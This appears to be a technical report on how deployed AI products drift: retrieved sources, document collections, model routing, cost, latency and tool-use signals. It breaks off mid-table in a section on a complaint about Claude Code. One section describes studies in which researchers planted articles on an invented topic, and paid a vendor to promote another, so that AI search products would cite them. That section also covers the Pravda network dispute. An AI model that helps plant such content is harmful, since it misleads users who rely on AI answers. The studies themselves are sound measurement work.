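The websites a product draws on change less between runs than the individual pages do. Jiang and colleagues ran 80 questions 20 times each and found that two runs of GPT-5.5 Instant shared 29% of their candidate pages but 40% of their sites. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which tracked sources on election topics, also found more overlap for sites than for pages. In Japan, page overlap between days was about 8% for long-standing issues such as nuclear power and under 3% for constitutional amendment, which was more in the news. Using the same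 alert threshold for source changes on every topic would therefore raise false alarms on topics in the news or miss real changes on others.

Marketing firms reported that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell sharply in September 2025. None of the academic audits described here followed ChatGPT's citations through that month, so they can't confirm this. Chen and Koudas's data from 2026 suggest how such a fall could happen without any change in search results. ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them, and at the same rank their odds of being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages. A small change in how the model chooses which results to cite could therefore change Reddit's share of citations considerably.

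These audits may also describe the programming interfaces better than the consumer products. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict which pages ChatGPT cites on its website, using results from Google and from OpenAI's programming interface. Together, the two sources contained only 26% to 28% of the cited pages and about half of the cited sites.

### When only the documents change

Sources can change a lot without changing the answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) kept the model, the prompt and the number of retrieved documents constant and changed only the collection, expanding it from one part of FineWeb, a large archive of web text, to seven. For each of 400 factual questions, the system retrieved eight documents from each version of the collection and answered twice.

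The two answers give a baseline for random variation. If $\bar{w}$ is the average agreement between answers from the same collection and $\bar{c}$ the average agreement between answers from different collections, the change due to the documents is

$$D = (1-\bar{c}) - (1-\bar{w})$$

Answers from different collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same collection also differed 10.9% of the time. The larger collection added about 10 percentage points of disagreement. A developer who compared one answer from before the update with one from after it would have estimated about twice the actual effect.

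Accuracy, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference, fell by only 1.5 points. Of 800 paired answers, 46 stopped matching and 34 started matching, so these changes mostly cancelled out. Another 155 pairs changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, which did not affect accuracy.

For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times it used the small collection and another both times it used the large one. For example, when asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it answered *The Devastator* with the small collection and *The Executor* with the large one. Some changes were improvements, such as giving a correct name instead of saying it didn't know.

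The size of the effect depends on the questions. In a second test, on 200 trivia questions, only five answers changed in this consistent way, and accuracy rose slightly. Ning and Li tested a growing collection rather than one whose facts had changed. On the main test, the model did slightly better without any documents. The shop's assistant, however, can't know the refund rules without the help pages, so editing those pages could have a larger effect.

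In the experiment, the two collections had on average only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents in common, yet 79% of the answers had the same meaning. Low overlap between the retrieved documents is therefore a reason to compare the answers, but it is weak evidence that they have changed.

### Why a score on a frozen collection goes out of date

Researchers usually test retrieval on a frozen collection of documents, with a fixed list of which ones are relevant to each question. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such results last. It used 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, and documents collected from ten code repositories in October 2024 and again in October 2025.

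In that year the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. Much of the material had moved to other repositories, so the later collection still supported all but one of the 640 key facts needed for the answers. Under the old list of relevant documents, a system would have received no credit for finding the new ones, so Kuissi and colleagues had a language model judge relevance again for the new collection.

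Even with new judgments, 12 of the 14 retrieval methods scored lower on a measure that rewards relevant passages that don't repeat one another in the top ten results. BM25 fell most in relative terms, from 0.228 to 0.187, while one of the best embedding models fell only from 0.503 to 0.480. The order of the methods changed little on one measure and more on another. A test on a frozen collection can therefore help a developer choose a method, but it doesn't predict the method's score a year later.

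The choice of embedding model mattered more than the year's changes to the documents. On the 2025 collection, scores ranged from 0.276 to 0.482 depending on the embedding model, whereas no method's score moved by more than 0.05 between the two years. If the shop replaces its embedding model, it should repeat its retrieval tests even if the help pages haven't changed. Keeping the old model has a drawback too. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that an embedding model learns from text up to a certain date and becomes less suitable as queries and documents change, for example when the shop starts selling products with new names.

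### Planted content and the Pravda dispute

Some people publish documents so that AI products will retrieve them. To test how easily this works, Liu and colleagues invented a concept and posted articles about it on public platforms that AI search products often cite. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 products cited the articles. The choice of platform mattered more than volume, since 40 posts on a new WordPress site got no citations in a week. They also paid a marketing vendor 14 dollars to promote another invented topic, and one product cited the vendor's posts within an hour. Both topics were new to the web, so no other pages competed with the posts. Changing the answer to a question that many reliable pages already cover would probably be harder.

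The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant prompts. It warned that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

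*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes both the scale and the explanation. The researchers object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts about Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Nearly all of those citations came from Microsoft's Copilot and concerned obscure claims. The researchers attribute them to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. However, someone could create a data void deliberately by inventing an event, and the citations alone don't reveal the publisher's intent.

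Two broader studies also found few signs of the network. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 answers in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers, ranging from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, but only two links led to Pravda sites. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

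The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a much higher rate by testing only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (28% of those that repeated a claim), and Mistral did so in about 34% (48% of those that repeated a claim).

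These results are compatible because the studies used different questions. Suppose 1% of a product's questions fall into data voids, and it repeats false claims in 70% of those answers and 2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 2.7%. If a news event raises that share of questions to 5%, the overall rate doubles to 5.4%, although the product handles each kind of question as before. None of these studies measured how often users ask questions that fall into data voids, so they don't show how often people see false claims in practice.

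The usual retrieval signals detect this problem poorly. A search in a data void still returns results, so the rate of empty results stays low. Mistral's answer to GDI's researchers included the claim that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye and named the Russian defence ministry as the source, so a check of citation support could have passed it. Claude sometimes searched without leaving citations, so GDI had to identify the sources from the text of its answers.

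Blocking known sites may improve source metrics more than it improves the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, each with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. A developer who tracked only domain shares would have concluded that the list had solved the problem.

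## Which model answered, how fast and at what cost?

Answers can change when a different model writes them, even if customers ask the same questions and the product retrieves the same documents. The shop's assistant might use a cheap model for most requests and an expensive one for disputed refunds. If an engineer changes the rule for choosing between them, the 88% from the test may no longer apply to the assistant, even though neither model has changed.

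### How products choose a model

Some routers, such as the one GPT-5 launched with, pass only the harder questions to a reasoning model, which works through hidden intermediate steps before it answers. This saves time and money on easy questions, but the router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has tried to answer it. Users may not notice which model was chosen. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT's "Instant" option passed a request to a reasoning model in mid-2026, it didn't always display a record of the thinking if the reasoning was brief.

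A product can also route by topic. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT sent the parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), this changed on 3 October, when OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model. OpenAI judged the updated model to be as good as the reasoning model on such conversations and started sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. The share of distressed users who got a reasoning model would have fallen sharply, but if OpenAI's judgment was right, the quality of the answers did not fall.

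The user's subscription can also affect which model answers. In late October 2026, the ChatGPT menu offered paying users "GPT-6". OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the name covered two models. GPT-6 Sol answered at the ordinary thinking levels, and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" level, which the Plus plan didn't include.

Heavy load can also cause a request to go to another model. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has an automatic mode that switches models mainly when the current one reaches a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a week of Copilot's logs from June 2026 and found a change of model in about 6.4% of sessions. Some users had changed models by hand, often after errors. Just before a change, 36% of calls were unsuccessful, compared with 8% normally. When users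 switched from manual choice to the automatic mode and got a different model, the new model was weaker in 52% of cases.

Many products have a fallback, a model that takes over when the first choice fails or the user reaches a limit. In August 2025, subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version, the technology news site The Decoder reported. A fallback can change without the main model changing. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a new small model that users couldn't select from the menu became the fallback for GPT-5.5 Instant.

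So a product's name is a poor guide to the model behind it. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from coding agents on GitHub, Copilot's agent accounted for 98.8% of the runs, but the underlying model was a version of Claude in 56.4% of sessions and a version of GPT in 17.5%. Another 25.3% of sessions have no model recorded, so Claude's true share could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. With that much data missing, a change in logging could look like a change in routing.

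### The signals

| Signal | How to compute it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Model share | Share of requests that each model version answers, for each intent | Gaps in the logs |
| Fallback rate | Share of requests that a substitute model answers because of an error, a limit or a lack of capacity | Higher or lower usage limits |
| Reasoning effort | The effort setting of each request and the number of reasoning tokens | Harder questions |
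| Time to first token | Time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer | A short opening remark before the real answer |
| Median and 99th-percentile latency | The time within which half, or 99%, of requests finish | Slow tools or longer answers |
| Tokens | New input, cached input and output tokens per request, counted separately | Longer conversations |
| Cache hit rate | Share of input tokens that the provider reads from a cache | Longer pauses between messages |
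| Cost per completed task | Spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of completed tasks | A new definition of "completed" |

The shop needs to know what share of each intent's requests goes to each model, because a change in the intent mix can otherwise look like a change in the router. Suppose its router sends 30% of refund requests to the expensive model but only 2% of billing and account requests. With the intent mix from the test, the expensive model answers 7.6% of all requests. If refunds grow from 20% to 30% of traffic and billing shrinks from 50% to 40%, that share rises to 10.4%, even though the router hasn't changed.

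A model's share of use also depends on whether one counts sessions, messages, calls or users. The Copilot logs contain 13.5 million sessions, 95 million user messages and 760 million model calls. Calls outnumber messages because the agent calls the model repeatedly while it works on one message. A model that handles a few long jobs can therefore have a large share of calls but a small share of users.

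A log needs more than the name of the reasoning-effort setting, because the amount of reasoning behind that name can change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened Extended by mistake and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, although the names of the model and setting stayed the same. Counting reasoning tokens could have revealed this. Anthropic also changed the default effort of Claude Code in 2026. Names can also change when the effort doesn't. In June 2026, OpenAI renamed Standard to Medium and Extended to High, so in a log that stores only names, the setting would appear to have changed. OpenAI warns that thinking times aren't comparable between models, since it tunes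 each model separately.

Time to first token measures how long a user waits for an answer to begin. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer later. That could greatly reduce the time to first token even if the complete answer arrives no sooner, so a developer who compares GPT-6 with an older model should also measure the time to the end of the answer.

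### Claude requests on the wrong servers

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces part of the problem to routing. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that would accept prompts of up to a million tokens. On 5 August, some ordinary short requests, at first about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, began going to these servers by mistake and getting worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

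About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a rare error reaches many people if each of them sends many messages. If every message has the same independent probability $p$ of going to the wrong server, a user who sends $n$ messages has at least one misrouted message with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At 0.8%, this probability reaches 30% after 45 messages, which a programmer may send in a few days. But the errors weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. For a given number of misrouted messages, sticky routing affects fewer users but gives each of them more bad answers in a row. This is partly why the complaints were confusing, as some people had serious trouble while others noticed nothing.

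The rate also varied with the service customers used to access the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Developers using Anthropic's own service might have seen the problem every day, while those using Google's would have had almost no chance of seeing it.

Two other bugs appeared in late August and made the diagnosis harder. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The other came from an approximate method that Anthropic's software used to pick out the most probable next tokens quickly. On certain configurations, this method sometimes dropped the most probable token. Whether it did depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An older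 workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody at first connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change. The problem would have been hard to detect in its early phase. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points, far less than the random variation in a test of a thousand questions. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, which such a test could detect, but only if its questions passed through the same router as users' requests.

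The model share would probably not have helped either. These requests specified Sonnet 4 and reached servers that ran Sonnet 4, so the requested-model and responding-model fields would have matched. Detecting the error from a trace would also require recording which group of servers handled the request. Anthropic's customers don't have that field and could only have compared answers over time, as outside tests of which model an API serves do.

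Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began, and finished releasing the fix on its own platforms by 16 September. It said it had developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which a developer can run on the text of the answers without judging their quality.

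### The rise and removal of GPT-5's router

In August 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed which models people used by launching a router with GPT-5. Before then, people who wanted a reasoning model had to choose one from a menu. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to get a better model.

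Altman's figures count users, not messages. If the 7% of free users who used a reasoning model sent it one message in ten, and wrote as many messages as other free users, reasoning models would have answered only 0.7% of free users' messages. The share would have been higher if they wrote more than others. The figures also combine requests that the router sent to a reasoning model with requests where the user chose one, so they don't measure the effect of the router alone.

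After the launch, users complained that the new ChatGPT had less personality. Some also suspected that expensive requests were being routed to cheap models to save money, but they had no way to check. OpenAI had disclosed little about its earlier products either, and William Falcon of the AI company Lightning AI told Fortune (2025) that even GPT-4 might have used routing. OpenAI soon let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes and brought back an older model, GPT-4o.

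On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, a plan that cost about five dollars a month. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice and these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a *WIRED* report that gives another reason. According to an unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning was also expensive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the removal mainly as a way to save money. OpenAI hasn't published data showing how much each reason mattered.

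If the source is right, the router sent more people to the stronger model, which should have improved answers to hard questions, but latency rose and some users stayed away. A developer who tracked only the share of answers that used reasoning would have considered the router a success.

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 they had to turn it on under a menu item called "Configure". In June, it became a setting that let Instant pass harder questions to Medium, the lowest thinking level. OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide on 14 September 2026, thirteen months after the launch. ChatGPT Business still had a version of it in late October.

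By late 2026, the model behind a ChatGPT answer depended mostly on the user's plan, the thinking level they chose and whether they had reached a limit, though ChatGPT could still switch models for safety reasons. When subscribers on the 200-dollar Pro plan used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. OpenAI's release notes announced on 7 October that the free and Go plans would use GPT-6 Luna, but its help page about GPT-6 still named GPT-5.6 Luna later that month. The help page may have been out of date, but a researcher repeating a test of the free product couldn't have learned from the two pages which model to test.

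### How a small change in routing raises the bill

The average cost of a request is the cost of each model weighted by its share of requests:

$$C = \sum_m r_m \, c_m$$

Here $r_m$ is the share of requests that model $m$ answers, and $c_m$ is its average cost per request. Suppose a shop's cheap model costs 1 cent per request and its expensive model costs 10 cents. If the expensive model answers 1% of requests, the average cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 cents. If its share rises to 7%, the average is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.63 cents. The shop's bill rises by about 50%, even though its customers send the same requests as before.

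The example uses shares of requests, but Altman's figures are shares of users, so putting them into the same formula would be a mistake. If the share of users who sent one message in ten to the expensive model rose from 1% to 7%, the average cost would rise from 1.009 to 1.063 cents, or by about 5%.

A 50% increase could equally come from longer prompts, more retries or a higher price. To find the cause, the shop has to log the model, the tokens and the price of each request separately. Even then it won't know whether the money was well spent. Suppose the cheap model settles half of all disputed refunds and the expensive one settles 90%. The cheap model costs 2 cents per settled refund and the expensive one about 11 cents. But if staff have to resolve every remaining case at 4 dollars each, the average disputed refund costs 2.01 dollars with the cheap model and 50 cents with the expensive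 one. The comparison depends on which costs the shop counts. It also depends on how the shop decides that a case is settled, because a customer who stops writing may have received the refund or given up.

### Heavy tails in coding agents

An average may describe a typical chatbot request fairly well, but it usually doesn't describe a typical agent job, because a few very long jobs take up much of the time and money. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026. At the providers' list prices, the average session cost 9.70 dollars, but half of all sessions cost 61 cents or less. The most expensive 1%, roughly 43 sessions, cost at least about 178 dollars each and made up at least 18% of the total cost. For a team that runs a hundred sessions a week, one 178-dollar session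 would raise that week's average by almost 1.80 dollars.

Latency is skewed in the same way. In the Copilot logs, half of all tool calls finished within 0.17 seconds and 90% within 4.4 seconds, but the average was 16.7 seconds because a few commands, such as building a program, ran for minutes. Since the average overstates how long a typical call takes, a developer needs the median to track typical calls and a high percentile to track slow ones. The 99th percentile for tool calls was 79 seconds. Measuring it takes many more calls than measuring the median, because only one call in a hundred is slower.

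An agent can be slow because of its tools rather than its model. In TraceLab, the median request took 38 seconds and the average 4.3 minutes, and tools took up about 60% of the total response time. Session length is an even worse measure of model speed, because people leave sessions open overnight, and waiting for the user made up 92% of session time. Longer prompts also slow the model down. For Codex, the estimated median time to first token rose from about 1.5 seconds with 12,000 tokens of input to 2.9 seconds with 185,000.

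All these figures can change with the mix of users. Liu, Qiu and colleagues sorted Copilot's users into five types. The 7.6% who only asked questions and never triggered a tool used about 23,000 tokens per message, while the 9.2% who started long chains of work used 1.1 million. If a company gave the agent to more users who start long chains of work, its average cost would rise even if the agent handled every job as before. Token use per session also varied by day, averaging about 1.9 to 2.4 million at weekends, when there were fewer sessions, and 1.2 to 1.7 million on weekdays.

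The abstract of the Copilot study gives a total of 95 trillion tokens, but its table of totals lists 44.9 trillion prompt tokens and 39.3 billion output tokens. The output total is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It comes to 52 tokens per model call, yet half of all calls produced at least 247, which alone implies an average above 120. The study's percentiles are therefore safer to use than its totals. The data cover only one week in the United States, although the researchers say that the patterns were consistent from January to June 2026.

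### Cache hits

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes anything. The provider can cache the results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same text. Cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as new ones. Caching matters a great deal for agents because their prompts contain everything they have read and done so far and grow with each step. In TraceLab, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Even at the lower price, reading them made up 59.5% of the cost, compared with 11.2% for everything the models wrote.

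The cache helps less after the user pauses or the model changes. In the Copilot logs, the average hit rate was about 90% while the agent was working on one message. It dropped to 55% on the first call after the user's next message, because the provider deletes cached results that nobody has used for a while. If the user replied within two minutes, the median hit rate was 95% or more. It was about 70% after two to ten minutes and close to zero after longer breaks. When the model also changed, the average fell to 8%, since one model can't use results that another has stored.

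These differences greatly affect cost. At the prices for GPT-5.5 in TraceLab, a million new input tokens cost 5 dollars and a million cached ones cost 50 cents. A 100,000-token prompt costs 9.5 cents at a cache hit rate of 90%, about 25 cents at 55% and 46 cents at 8%. An engineer who inserts the current time at the top of the prompt could cause a similar increase, because everything after the changed text becomes new input.

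Compaction also causes cache misses in long sessions. When the prompt approaches the model's limit, the agent replaces older material with a summary. This happened in only 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens. Compaction typically removed 73% of the prompt, and the new text no longer matched the cache. Compaction can also affect quality, since the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

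### Why cost and latency don't measure quality

Cost can rise while answer quality improves, stays the same or gets worse. If a router sends more hard questions to a stronger model, cost and quality may rise together. If users take longer breaks between messages, the cache expires and cost rises, but the model reads the same text and should answer equally well. If an agent's commands keep failing, it may keep retrying, which also raises cost. About 9% of user messages in the Copilot logs led to such loops, with a median of 36 model calls, compared with 4 or 5 for a typical message. A cost increase caused by these loops is a sign of trouble, although the agent may still finish the job.

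Costs can also fall for good or bad reasons. A team may have removed useless steps from the prompt, or the agent may have started to give up early. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, answers came faster and each one needed less computation. OpenAI said it was looking for the best balance between quality and speed, but it didn't publish how much the change reduced quality.

Cost and latency are still worth watching because a developer can measure them for every request within seconds, without reading any text. The Copilot study covers 3.2 million users but includes no prompts or answers. It therefore lists the lack of quality signals as a limitation and can't show whether the expensive sessions achieved more than the cheap ones. To find out, a developer has to grade a sample of answers from before and after the change, separately for each kind of request and each model.

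## What does a change in tool use reveal?

Cost and latency indicate how much work a product did, and tool calls show what it did. Before the shop's assistant refunds the kettle, it should check the customer's identity and then find the order. If the shop logs every call with its arguments and result, it can notice a missing identity check without reading the conversation. However, tool use also changes when customers bring different tasks or engineers alter the tools, so a shift in tool use has several possible causes.

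| Signal | How to compute it | A cause other than the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use rate | Share of requests with at least one tool call | More questions that need no lookup |
| Calls per task | Median and 90th percentile of tool calls per task | Longer tasks, or a tool that now does two steps at once |
| Tool mix | Each tool's share of all calls | A new tool that replaces an old one |
| Order | Share of tasks in which a required step comes before the action that depends on it | Customers who have already logged in |
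| Invalid arguments | Share of calls that the tool rejects because a value is missing or malformed | Stricter checks in the tool |
| Failures | Share of valid calls that return an error | An outage at a supplier |
| Retries | Share of failed calls that the model repeats unchanged | Brief network faults |
| Interruptions | Number of times users stop the agent, per 1,000 calls | Users who watch more closely |

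The error signals need careful definitions because a failed command isn't always a mistake. An agent fixing a bug may first run a failing test to confirm that the bug exists. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) count a repeated failure only when the agent makes the same failed attempt on the same files twice in a row, which excludes cases where the agent changed its approach in between.

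### Why order and ratios often say more than counts

Counts of tool calls don't show whether a refund came before or after the identity check, because the trace contains one check, one order lookup and one refund either way. The shop can instead compute the share of refunds that come after a successful check, which should be 100%.

Counts also depend heavily on the size of the task. Half of the Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed had 13 tool calls or fewer, but the average was 43.6, and a tenth of sessions had more than 111. Dividing one count by another, such as reads by edits, removes some of this effect because a longer task usually needs more of both.

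A ratio such as reads per edit still depends on the kind of work. Suppose a coding agent reads 60 files and makes 3 edits when it investigates an unexplained fault, but reads 20 files and makes 20 edits when it applies a known change. In a week with two investigations and one known change, it reads 140 files and makes 26 edits, or 5.4 reads per edit. In a week with one investigation and four known changes, it also reads 140 files but makes 83 edits, or 1.7 reads per edit. The ratio falls by more than two thirds even though the agent does each kind of work exactly as before.

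Badertdinov and Golubev tested how much such measures reveal, using 143,209 traces of coding agents on benchmark tasks. The agents had different tools, so a program first sorted their calls into common categories, such as searching, reading, editing and testing. In a check on 500 calls, the program's main category matched the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time. The researchers then profiled each of 111 combinations of model, software and settings using its traces from half of the code repositories, and tried to identify it from its traces on the other half.

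A profile with the shares of four kinds of action identified the right combination in 62.6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Adding four measures, mostly of sequence, such as how often the agent switched tools and whether it finished without checking its work, raised this to 85.1%. Neither profile used the total number of calls. Some of the accuracy may come from differences in the tasks, which the researchers couldn't fully control.

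A developer might use such a profile to notice that a supplier has replaced the model behind an unchanged name, but it wouldn't show whether the new model was better. The same study found 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed that much only 6.4% of the time. Upgrades can also change the number of actions. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, partly because the newer model put more of its work into scripts.

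Baselines don't transfer between products either. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), coding agents solved visual puzzles by writing a program. The median number of tool calls before an agent first wrote to the program file was 3 for Codex, 7 for Claude Code and 19 for Google's Gemini CLI. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) estimates how much an agent explores by a similar measure, the number of turns before its first edit. It also counts how often an agent returns to a file it has already edited, and interprets this as uncertainty about the edit. The same pattern would be routine in a product whose instructions require a final check of every changed file.

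### How an unchanged model comes to use its tools differently

A model chooses tools based on the names, descriptions and argument lists that the product puts in its prompt, so rewording a description changes the prompt. If the shop changed the description of its order tool from "finds an order by number" to "use this for any question about a purchase", the assistant would probably look up orders more often, even for customers who only want to know the return period.

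The product may also control which tool descriptions the model sees. *Claude Codes 3* quotes an Anthropic announcement about tools that connect to Claude Code through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. If these tools' descriptions would fill more than 10% of the model's context, Claude Code leaves them out and lets the model search for tools when it needs them. A user who connects one more service could cross that threshold and change how the model finds the tools from all the other services.

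An agent's permissions directly affect which tools it uses. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), researchers made Claude edit files through Python scripts instead of its usual editing tools. A log of calls to the editing tools would have shown no edits, although Claude was still changing files. On SWE-bench tasks, the restriction also raised output tokens by 40%, which the researchers attribute partly to the extra text needed to write an edit as a script.

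The software around the model has a similar effect. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.7 used a dedicated reading tool for 90.5% of its file reads in Claude Code, but for only 5.5% in a generic program that relied on shell commands. A developer who switched from Claude Code to the generic program and counted only calls to the reading tool would conclude that the model had almost stopped reading files.

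Error rates depend on how strict the tools are. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and reports that Claude Code rejects an edit unless the text to be replaced appears exactly once in the file. Gemini CLI tries looser matches and, if those fail, asks a model to repair the edit. The same slightly wrong edit could count as a failure in Claude Code and a success in Gemini CLI. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven, dropped its own editing tool and adopted Claude Code's strict rule, so its failure rates before and after that change aren't comparable.

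A change in what a tool returns can also change how many calls the assistant makes. If the shop's order lookup starts to include the refund status, the assistant no longer needs a separate call for it. If the lookup starts to cut off long orders, the assistant may need several calls to see the whole order. Misleading information elsewhere in the prompt can also lead to extra calls. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes two Claude models that corrected code in response to review comments. They read or searched a file in 0.4% of runs in July and 2.3% in October. The model versions were the same, but the October experiments included comments that pointed to the wrong place in the code, and most of the extra lookups came from those runs. Claude Code had also been updated between July and October.

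The number of interruptions and approvals depends on how the product asks for permission. By 12 November 2026, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in "auto" mode; previously, only three plans did. In a conversation on Willison's blog, an Anthropic employee said he no longer remembered pressing "allow". A fall in manual approvals after such a change is weak evidence that users trust the agent more. Counts of user messages can also be wrong, according to METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), because when one agent starts another, its instructions can look like something a person typed. METR found no obvious errors of this kind in 100 messages from its most advanced user, but the risk grows as people run more agents together.

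### How much agents do between prompts

The number of actions an agent takes per prompt is one measure of its autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A model classified the decisions in each session and attributed about 70% of planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

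These figures depend on who is using the product. A typical prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed an expert. The gap appeared within every kind of work. However, the expertise ratings come from the same transcripts and are based partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. Poor performance by the agent could therefore affect the user's expertise rating.

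The work also changed during those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. These jobs need different tools, so the tool mix probably shifted too.

### One team's complaint about Claude Code

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that since February the agent had become too unreliable for complex engineering (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). Other users were making similar complaints, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

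Laurenzo's complaint came with a long analysis of Claude Code's logs. The analysis was mainly the work of the programmer Ben Vanik, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Laurenzo. Vanik also posted the text, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from his data, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from four software projects, between 30 January and 1 April.

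| Signal | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

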